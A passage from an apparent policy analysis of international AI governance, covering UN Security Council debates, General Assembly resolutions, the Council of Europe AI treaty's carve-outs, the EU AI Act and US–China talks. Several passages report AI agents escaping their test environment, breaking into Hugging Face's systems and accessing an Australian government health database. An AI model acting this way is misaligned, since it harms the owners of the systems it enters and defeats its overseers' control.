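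Switzerland also has domestic aims. According to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), the government hoped to present the country as a centre of research and innovation, with human rights as one focus of the summit. In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin emphasised international law and urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance.

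Switzerland has a modest budget for the 2027 summit, about 6 million Swiss francs according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, and the government plans to ask private sponsors to contribute. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported that, to save money, the government has decided not to hold a meeting of heads of state and government. It hopes instead for partnerships, specific projects and joint roadmaps that will last beyond the summit.

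Members of every group in the Swiss parliament have put forward a motion for a more ambitious summit and the funding it would need, and the government has recommended accepting it. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, described the motion in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*. He wants Geneva to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme AI risks, as already exists for nuclear energy and large banks, and proposes that a Swiss institute test AI models independently. Under his plan, stronger safety rules would also serve a national interest, because Switzerland would become the place where other countries negotiate them.

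## United Nations debates: regional conflicts and access to technology

At the United Nations, governments not invited to Bletchley Park can speak about AI on the same terms as everyone else. The Security Council and the General Assembly have both taken up the subject. The Security Council has 15 members and can adopt resolutions that bind every state, but any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto them. The General Assembly includes all 193 member states and can decide by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but those on AI are only recommendations.

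Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea made AI the main event of its Council presidency in September 2025.

### Wars and cyberattacks in the 2025 debate

President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea chaired the debate on 24 September 2025, and states outside the Council could also join. The delegates had no draft text to sign or refuse, so their speeches can indicate only what they might demand in a real negotiation. The transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), comes from speech-recognition software and garbles some names. But it gives the speeches at length, so readers can check whether any speakers made their state's consent depend on what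 other states did.

| State | Concern | What the speaker wanted | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Weapons used in its conflict with India | A ban on uses of AI without meaningful human control; communication about AI and nuclear weapons | Framing |
| Poland | Russian cyberattacks | A forum for sharing experience; Council rules on AI in war | Framing |
| Yemen | Houthi propaganda and attacks on shipping | AI to monitor a ceasefire and trace smuggled arms | Framing |
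| Algeria | Sovereignty, an arms race, unequal access | A global dialogue that deals with all three | Framing, close to a condition |
| Somalia | Dependence on foreign technology | Global standards; fair access; support for African programmes | Framing |
| United States | Overregulation, "social equity", "existential risk" | No central international control; wider use of American AI | Refusal without conditions |

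Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, spoke most directly about a war. According to the UN press summary *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he said that autonomous loitering munitions and fast cruise missiles "were used by one nuclear armed State against another" for the first time during the fighting with India earlier that year. Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find a target. Asif concluded that AI makes it easier to start a war, leaves less time for diplomacy once one has begun, and mixes cyber, physical and information attacks in ways that are hard to predict.

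He then set out seven principles, including a larger role for developing countries and opposition to technological monopolies. None required India to do anything before Pakistan would sign an agreement, and he did not mention Kashmir, the territory that both countries claim. The rival explanation, relative power, explains Pakistan's position equally well. India has the stronger conventional forces, so limits on autonomous weapons would suit Pakistan even if the two had not just fought.

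President Karol Nawrocki of Poland reported more than 100,000 confirmed cyber incidents in his country in 2024 and blamed them mainly on Russia. He said AI could help shield against such attacks and that three weeks earlier he had signed a proposal for a national technology fund. He also wanted the Council to take the lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and to enforce them, though Russia could veto them.

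Yemen's vice-president, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, said the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls the capital, use AI for propaganda and advanced technology to attack shipping. He wanted AI used to track their movements and to assure donors that aid reaches the people who need it. He ended by calling for peoples' right to self-determination. He may have been speaking about his own cause, since he led a movement for the independence of southern Yemen at the time.

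Poland and Yemen were not on the Council, so they had no vote to withhold. Pakistan, Algeria and Somalia had votes as elected members, but they also set no conditions.

Other speakers mentioned national interests in passing, without asking another state to give anything up. Bangladesh's envoy warned that disinformation from abroad spreads fast in a densely populated country, and the president of Kyrgyzstan mentioned his country's candidacy for a Council seat. Russia's delegate cited an International Monetary Fund projection that AI could take over nearly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide.

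Morocco made one of the few suggestions that could have led to a binding obligation. Its delegate proposed that the Council consider an approach like Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. An AI equivalent would require states to keep dangerous AI capabilities from the same groups. Morocco, too, was not a Council member, and it did not make its support for other measures conditional on this one.

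### African demands for access

Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, came closest to setting a condition when he said that the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance "cannot achieve its noble purposes if it does not address" three concerns: states' sovereignty over their data, the need for rules on military AI, and equal opportunities for countries to obtain the technology. On the third, he said that internet coverage in Africa was 38 per cent, against a global average above 68 per cent, and that the continent had 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of global capacity to store and process data.

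Attaf made the dialogue's success depend on these concerns, but he did not say that Algeria would stay away or vote against its results. He also did not specify how much money or computing power would satisfy him. The General Assembly had created the dialogue a month earlier, so Algeria had no founding text left to reject.

Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, likewise described capacity building (help with computing power, data, skills and institutions), technology transfer and equitable access as a "prerequisite for shared digital progress". Both men were describing a substantive linkage, since they believed rules would not work in countries without the means to apply them, but neither made this a bargaining demand. Kabba explained the strength of African feeling by recalling that ships had carried Africans into slavery and that gunpowder had devastated the continent.

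President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders hold Africans' data and control the technology Africans use. He asked for partnerships with the African Union and more support for African research and skills. But he listed global standards for responsible use before access, and did not suggest that Somalia would accept the standards only in return for access.

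Governments do not always announce their conditions in public, and some of these states may have bargained harder in closed meetings than their speeches suggest. Their votes in the General Assembly are a better test.

### The American refusal and the Russian objection

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He also called "ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" dangers to progress. Equity and climate policy divide the two main American parties, and this part of the speech would have been familiar to Trump's supporters. Kratsios listed catastrophic AI risk alongside them, treating the main concern of the Bletchley summit as another of his domestic opponents' causes.

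Kratsios stated a limit on what the United States would accept and named no concession that could change it. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set excludes any agreement that gives an international body control over AI, but it can include one that leaves each government free to choose its own policy, as the New Delhi declaration did five months later. Other governments therefore had little reason to offer the United States a side payment and more reason to remove language it disliked. Kratsios also promoted American exports of complete AI systems to allies and trade partners, but did not tie them to votes at the UN.

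Russia objected to using the Council as the forum. Its delegate doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's mandate, complained that Western states were overrepresented there, and said they might use it to preserve their technological lead. He dismissed the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Paris, and a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, as closed gatherings whose texts could not serve as a basis for common rules. Russia wanted universal agreements that gave states the leading role and took account of all participants' "legitimate interests".

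Russia's statement is closer to a real condition than most of the speeches about wars, because Russia named features that a negotiation must have. Its acceptance of the New Delhi declaration is consistent with its demand for a more inclusive process, though the declaration also required very little of anyone. Russia's complaint about Western votes in the Security Council is less convincing, since it can veto any resolution there.

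China's representative, Ma Zhaoxu, raised both safety and trade. He wanted AI to stay under human control and opposed lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. He also attacked "high fences around a small yard", alluding to American officials' phrase for their export controls on advanced technology. Lifting those controls would directly help Chinese companies, but Ma did not make China's support for safety rules conditional on it.

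### The 2026 meeting on frontier AI

On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements in that year's General Assembly session mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

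The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council alongside Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess the most capable models and verify what others were doing.

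To justify bringing AI before the Council, France argued that the technology makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and so falls within the Council's responsibility for peace. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot wanted AI capabilities to advance no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control them. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI.

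Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, supported rigorous testing of frontier models, greater government access to information about what AI companies are doing, and stronger defences against attacks that use AI. In his speech, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he also mentioned jobs and the protection of children, and looked forward to "a single set of global principles and standards". He did not say whether these should be binding or who would enforce them, but he praised Britain's close work with the United States on AI safety. The emphasis on security fits the reason Britain gave for refusing the Paris statement.

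Kratsios repeated the American position almost unchanged, though a year of serious incidents seems to have changed his tone. International dialogue, he said, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, he argued that governments should share good practice so that each could build its own expertise: "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." In the reported passages, he no longer ridiculed existential risk. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he said the administration had acted to keep frontier AI advancing "safely and responsibly".

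China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date" and said companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. In the same speech he attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology that force countries to choose sides. The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI* took this as a reference to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative that India had joined in February. Fu also said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. As in 2025, China called for both safety and access to technology without making either a condition of the other.

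Russia's deputy representative, Alexander Lepkin, agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide what controls to impose. He also insisted that international dialogue be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. Requiring consensus would give Russia a veto outside the Council as well. Russia was closer to the United States than to France on who should regulate AI companies, although it supported a coordinating role for the UN.

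The published accounts of the meeting report no resolution or joint statement. France and the companies had asked for common rules, while two permanent members had said control should remain national. Either could have vetoed a resolution creating an international regulator. Even a statement by the Council's president would have needed the agreement of all 15 members.

The change of president explains better than the American lead in AI why the United States went from sponsoring a UN text on AI to opposing UN governance of it. The country was already ahead in March 2024, when President Biden's diplomats sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The lead may still explain why Washington does not want to share its technology with a rival. Trump himself cited relative power, not domestic opinion, after meeting President Xi Jinping that week. He told reporters that he had little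 interest in deeper cooperation on AI with China: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot."

### What the General Assembly agreed on access

The Assembly adopted the American text, which covers only non-military AI, without a vote in March 2024. More than 120 states co-sponsored it. They recognised that AI could speed up development and wanted developers to design, test and use AI systems in keeping with the UN Charter and human rights. They also called for help to narrow the technological gap between rich and poor countries.

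In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, again by consensus. Asif later called it the first multilaterally agreed blueprint for AI capacity building. Its supporters called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, language China also uses to describe a world without American technology restrictions. The United States supported the resolution, as China had supported the American one.

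The sequence resembles a trade in which the United States obtained support for trustworthy AI and China obtained support for access. No public evidence shows that either country made its support conditional on the other's. Neither had to give up much, since the United States could endorse an open business environment in a non-binding text and keep its export controls, and China could endorse trustworthy AI without opening its companies to foreign inspection.

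In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad set of political commitments on technology. They agreed to create an international scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, and asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to fund capacity building. António Guterres delivered his proposals in 2025 and was still urging members to support them when he spoke to the Security Council that September.

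Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on how the two new bodies would work, and in August 2025 the Assembly created both in a single resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue gives every member state a place in discussions of AI governance. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025), speaking for China, called the resolution a significant step forward.

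The panel appealed to governments that wanted better evidence about risk, and the dialogue appealed to those left out of smaller meetings. Combining the two probably widened support for the resolution. They are also related, since delegates can use the panel's findings in the dialogue. But governments did not exchange concessions, because no state had to take on a significant burden to obtain either part.

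The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The United States could have blocked the appointments under a consensus rule, but in the Assembly it was outvoted.

The vote also helps to test how states were using their speeches the previous September. Pakistan, Poland, Yemen, Algeria and Somalia had all raised wars or unequal access to technology. Nobody had met their demands, yet none of them voted against the panel or abstained. This fits framing better than conditional bargaining, but the test is modest because the appointments required nothing of them and dozens of states did not vote at all.

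The Assembly had scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It asked the chairs of the first to summarise the discussion, so governments did not have to negotiate a declaration. Algeria hoped the dialogue would deal with access, but no government had to promise computing power or money there. This format made it easy for states with opposed views to attend. It also meant that governments seeking access could not withhold their agreement to a declaration until others offered those resources.

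This process gave developing countries a permanent place in the discussions, repeated recognition that they need help, and a list of voluntary ways to finance that help. It did not create a guaranteed fund, a right to computing power, or an obligation for richer states to transfer technology. The main carve-out in the financial terms is that funding is voluntary, so each potential donor can decide whether to give anything.

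Military AI is outside the mandates of both the panel and the dialogue. The Assembly discusses it separately, in a process that began with a resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands in December 2024. China's disarmament ambassador outlined proposals at informal exchanges held under that process in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Votes on autonomous weapons follow another separate process.

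Excluding military uses helped keep states with advanced armed forces in the civilian process. It also left concerns that governments raised from their own wars, such as Pakistan's about loitering munitions and Yemen's about weapons in Houthi hands, outside the two civilian AI bodies that the General Assembly created. The demand for access to technology, by contrast, appears in every major text, though only in voluntary form. African and other developing states make up much of the Assembly's majority, while each regional conflict matters most to the countries involved in it.

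The new panel has nevertheless worked on frontier risk. As the Assembly opened in September 2026, it published a brief on the dangers of AI agents that do not follow their makers' intentions, and described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Governments agreed to create the panel largely by talking about development and inclusion, but it now also provides independent evidence on safety. It cannot inspect companies or order them to change their models.

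### China's offers to developing countries

China has made more specific offers to developing countries than the Assembly has. In the 2025 debate, Ma promised 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. China also leads a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal set of states that meets to support capacity building. Fudan University reported that one of the group's events attracted more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations.

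Chinese diplomats have argued for wider access to AI for years. In December 2024, Fu told the Security Council that AI was not "a cake for a small group of people" (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*). In May 2026, China called for more cooperation on capacity building within the UN framework at another UN meeting (Zhang, 2026, *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*). However, Ma's promise of training did not include chips or computing time, which are what many poorer countries lack most.

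In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Two months later, Ma mentioned the proposal in the Council and said that the UN should have the central role in AI governance. The two aims are compatible if the organisation focuses on training and joint projects. If it began to set technical standards, China would have unusual influence over rules that it wants other countries to regard as universal.

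China could use the offers in exchange for support at the UN, but it has announced no requirement that recipients back its positions. Even without one, China can benefit, because officials who train on Chinese systems may later buy them and governments that value the help have a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing. The American exports programme creates a similar relationship through sales. The United States and China are competing for the same countries, which can deal with both as long as neither demands exclusivity.

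Companies provide some access to AI without any agreement between governments. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council in 2026 that his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. This was good publicity for Chinese technology. But a model with fewer restrictions can also help attackers, which makes it harder to bargain over access and safety together. A safety agreement that limited such models would reduce the access that many developing countries value. The two aims conflict in this substantive linkage, so negotiators who include both in a text must still decide how much of one to give up for the other.

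### The Norwegian–Finnish call

During the same week in September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, asked other leaders to support international controls on frontier AI. They called for mandatory, independent safety tests before a company deploys a new model and for international reporting of safety incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models reach dangerous levels of capability. More than 20 leaders, including the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, endorsed the call at first, and others joined later.

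The call goes further on safety than anything the Assembly has adopted on AI, and it does not require richer countries to provide technology in return. The United States and China, the two states with the most capable AI industries, did not sign it, although China supports international oversight within the UN. For the United States, a body that sets standards and verifies compliance is very close to the global control that Trump and Kratsios had rejected that week.

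Most of the companies that would have to undergo the tests are American or Chinese, so the governments that supported them were mainly asking others to accept limits. An explanation based on relative power would predict this position for states without frontier companies. These governments also have domestic reasons to worry, since an AI agent can reach their countries' hospital or government databases even though they have no say over how foreign companies train their models.

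A few days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed to the General Assembly that states consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He compared it to the UN's approach to climate change, where governments first agreed on a general treaty and negotiated specific obligations afterwards. Such a treaty could begin without the United States, but it would then need some way to bring in the countries where companies build the most capable models, or to protect its members from models built in non-member countries.

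## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

The Council of Europe has already negotiated a framework convention of the kind Singapore proposed, and its members weakened the text to bring in the United States. The organisation, which is separate from the European Union, has 46 member states and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Domestic constraints led to two of its carve-outs. Governments can choose not to apply the main obligations to private companies, and they can exclude national security entirely.

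### Who negotiated the treaty

In 2022, the member states assigned the drafting to a Committee on AI, in which only they could vote. Eleven non-member states also took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China, India and Russia did not. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia after it invaded Ukraine. The European Commission negotiated for the EU's 27 members.

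The fullest account of the talks is *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), by Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, including a government negotiator, a Commission official and two members of the committee's bureau, and concluded that the Commission and the United States dominated. The United States had no vote, but it had leverage because European governments wanted its signature. They wanted American support because the leading AI companies are American, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) pointed out.

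The United States also influenced who could take part in the drafting. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cited press reports that American officials had asked for a closed drafting group to keep countries' positions from becoming public. The secretariat reportedly recorded this as decided, although the committee had taken no formal decision. *The CoE Convention on AI*, from CAIDP, the research centre that Hickok and Rotenberg run, reports that civil society groups asked to return in January 2023 and the chair refused. They could still attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts. Because the drafting was secret, the evidence on who wanted what comes mainly from leaks, interviews and the drafts.

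### What parties must do

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to keep the design, use and retirement of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. If an AI system significantly affects people's rights, they must be able to obtain information about it, contest decisions based on it and complain to an authority.

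Governments must also identify and reduce risks, require tests before first use "where appropriate", and assess whether some uses need a ban. Each government must have an independent body to oversee compliance at home and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

The treaty does less about the dangers that worried ministers at Bletchley Park and Seoul. It discusses discrimination, surveillance and threats to democracy, but does not mention loss of control or AI that helps people make weapons. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. A company could therefore develop a dangerous frontier model in its laboratory without the treaty applying.

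### The option for private companies

The two carve-outs changed several times during the negotiations.

| Text | Private companies | National security and defence |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, June 2022 | Some stricter duties for the public sector only | Defence excluded |
| Working draft, July 2023 | Same scope as public bodies | No general exclusion, but exceptions where existing law allowed them |
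| Draft of December 2023 | Three options | Four options on security; a proposal to exclude defence |
| Final text, 2024 | Governments must address the risks but choose how | Parties may exclude security; defence excluded |

Governments and others commented on the first draft in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Switzerland wanted the treaty to reflect the different responsibilities of public and private actors. Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad" and doubted that many of the duties were feasible. The Council of Europe's own commission against racism regretted that the stricter rules covered only the public sector, because it believed discrimination was just as frequent and damaging in the private sector. Statewatch reported that British officials, writing while their country was between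 governments, did not ask for companies to be covered and warned against unnecessary burdens on them.

In June 2023 the United States proposed that the treaty bind only public bodies and those acting for them, unless a government declared that it would also apply the treaty to companies. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) called this unusual, since governments normally have to declare what they want to leave out. The American method would spare them the embarrassment of publicly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government exempted them.

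A month later the committee's chair proposed a scope that did not distinguish between public and private actors, in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The committee had not yet discussed that clause, so it does not show that governments had agreed to cover companies. By December the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave governments three options. One covered public and private actors equally. Another covered public bodies and asked governments only to take "appropriate steps" on private ones. The third covered both in principle but let governments deal with private risks gradually.

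The talks stalled at a meeting in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). This condition was much clearer than any that governments attached to their speeches at the United Nations. The five states were bargaining over the content of the treaty rather than another subject, so this was not issue linkage.

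American negotiators gave a domestic legal reason for their position. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, and President Biden could act only within existing law. His executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. His negotiators therefore said they could accept binding rules for government bodies and their contractors but not for other companies. This claim was plausible, since Congress had passed no general law on AI that a treaty could build on, but no vote in Congress tested it. Less is known about the reasons of the other four. Britain kept its position after a change of governing party, with Conservative ministers negotiating the clause and a Labour government signing the treaty.

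There is little sign that technology companies forced the American position. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and other firms took part, but Hoxtell found that their representatives said little once they realised the treaty would place no direct duties on companies. Their attendance fell considerably after July 2023. The companies may have stayed quiet because the American government was already defending their interests.

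In the final text, each party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration later. Hoxtell treats this as a victory for the American approach, although the Commission won the compulsory declaration. A government that chooses "other appropriate measures" can decide how much to ask of private companies, but no party can ignore them entirely, so the United States did not get everything it had proposed in 2023.

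The EU could concede this because its own AI Act would bind companies operating in Europe whatever the treaty required. Several member states, including France and Germany, also thought broad participation was more important than an ambitious text. In Putnam's terms, a weak agreement would do the EU little harm, whereas losing the American signature would have made the treaty look purely European.

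The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, had to give an advisory opinion before governments could adopt the treaty. It unanimously called the separate treatment of private companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified. Karine Caunes of CAIDP said the text did not fully cover the AI systems with the greatest impact, those in the private sector. Governments adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

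### The exclusion of national security

On national security the two main negotiators swapped roles. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, and the EU refused.

EU governments had already argued over national security in the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal excluded military uses but did not mention national security. Member states insisted on excluding security and intelligence as well, citing an article of the EU's founding treaty that leaves national security to each of them. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the Council of Europe talks. The exclusion in their own law is better evidence of a domestic constraint than a negotiator's claim to face one.

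American officials argued that democracies should not exempt themselves in the name of security. They also expected the treaty to be open to any government, and thought that security rules would keep out countries such as China that would not accept them. Relative power alone would hardly predict this position, since the United States has larger intelligence services than any European state and so had more to lose from restrictions. But its officials saw the treaty as a tool in their rivalry with China. Japan had raised a more practical objection in 2022, asking whether anyone could separate military from civilian purposes while a system was still being designed.

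The United States eventually accepted the exclusion because the EU could not change its position. The EU conceded on companies and the United States on security. Each had its own reasons, and Hoxtell does not report that either side offered its concession in return for the other's, although the result looks like an exchange.

The wording also became looser in the last months of negotiations. In three of the four options from December 2023, governments could exclude only "essential" security interests, and only "if" their activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and applies the exclusion "with the understanding that" the activities comply. A government that broke international law could lose the exemption under the earlier wording, but it is much less clear that it could under the final wording. Hoxtell counts the reference to human rights law as a success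 for civil society, but the December draft already had a firmer version. The treaty excludes national defence without any such condition.

In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), civil society groups had called on negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence, arguing that nothing justified an unconditional waiver of the usual legal safeguards. The Parliamentary Assembly also proposed limiting governments' ability to exclude security from the treaty, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

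### Keeping the treaty consistent with the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. EU institutions were still negotiating it when the treaty talks began, and the Commission did not want the treaty to settle questions that the EU had not yet decided.

In August 2022 the Commission told EU countries in a letter to stop negotiating the treaty, Statewatch reported. The Commission asked for more time to align the two texts at the committee's meeting in September. This effectively barred EU members from negotiating as individual states, as Global Partners Digital (2022) noted. In November EU governments gave the Commission its mandate, with the stated aim of protecting "the integrity of Union law". Serious negotiations began only in the spring of 2023.

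The EU delayed a treaty among more than 50 countries for the sake of a regional law, the AI Act. It also obtained a clause under which EU members apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, as long as they respect the treaty's purpose, and it brought in ideas from the Act, such as duties that increase with the severity of the risk. The delay helped the treaty somewhat, because once the Act existed, the EU had a ready way to comply.

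### Changing industrial priorities in Europe

The AI Act itself came under pressure from governments with AI companies to protect. In December 2022 EU governments agreed a common position that would extend some duties to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for the models underlying such systems. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead, and proposed codes of conduct for developers, with no penalties at first.

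France had Mistral AI, founded that April, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies hoped to compete with American developers and warned against heavy regulation. None of the three countries had changed its governing parties since the common position of 2022, so party politics does not explain their shift. The growth of domestic AI companies explains it better, although concern about Europe's technological lag behind the United States would have pushed them in the same direction.

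The three countries had nearly half of the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the law. In December 2023 they settled for a compromise that weakened the rules but kept them in place. All developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation, with some exceptions for open models, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

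Industry gained more in 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, were due to start on 2 August. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and delayed them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. But the law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

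Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause in 2025. The Commission attributed the delay to a more practical problem, the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. The delay is therefore good evidence that competitiveness had become more important in European policy, but weaker evidence that companies alone caused it.

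The postponement also affects the treaty. When the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act. Ten weeks later it postponed a central part of that Act, so companies will not face the main duties for high-risk systems until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain practices.

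### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported.

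The treaty is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, and it takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. At least three of the 15 member states that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain, must therefore ratify before the treaty can take effect.

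| Party | Carve-out it wanted | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Private companies | September 2024 | No |
| Britain | Private companies | September 2024 | No |
| Israel | Private companies | September 2024 | No |
| Canada | Private companies | February 2025 | No |
| Japan | Private companies | February 2025 | No |
| European Union | National security | September 2024 | May 2026 |

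The carve-out for companies probably won signatures. Five states reportedly made it a condition of signing, and all five signed after they got it. Canada and Japan signed on the last day of the Paris summit, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement. Flexibility also appealed to smaller countries. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt the measures to national legal systems, according to the news site Meta.mk.

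But none of the five has agreed to be bound. A government participant told Hoxtell that the United States was highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. Biden's negotiators had obtained terms that suited their domestic limits, but the next administration still had little interest in the treaty. The other four may still ratify. Their delay is weak evidence about the carve-out in particular, because Norway, which did not need it, has not ratified either.

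Of the parties that demanded a carve-out, only the EU has ratified the treaty. Its governments would not let the Commission negotiate on national security at all, so the EU probably could not have joined without the national security exclusion. None of the states that demanded the concession on companies has ratified yet.

Those states have also not had to say how they will treat their companies, because they can wait until they ratify to declare it. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, as the Parliamentary Assembly had urged. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead, although it was not among the states reported to have demanded that option.

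Even if the United States never ratifies, the remaining parties will find it hard to restore the stricter rule for everyone, because once the treaty is in force, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. But each government can extend the full obligations to its own companies at any time by changing its declaration.

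## The United States and China: AI safety alongside trade and chips

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier AI models, so a safety agreement that excludes either country would leave out much of the risk. China did not take part in the Council of Europe negotiations, and at the United Nations it called for global rules that Washington opposed. Since 2024 the two governments have also discussed AI directly, often during disputes over tariffs, Taiwan and computer chips. Linking AI safety to other issues would be easier in these talks than at a summit of 90 countries, because each government controls things that the other wants.

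### The first talks, in 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

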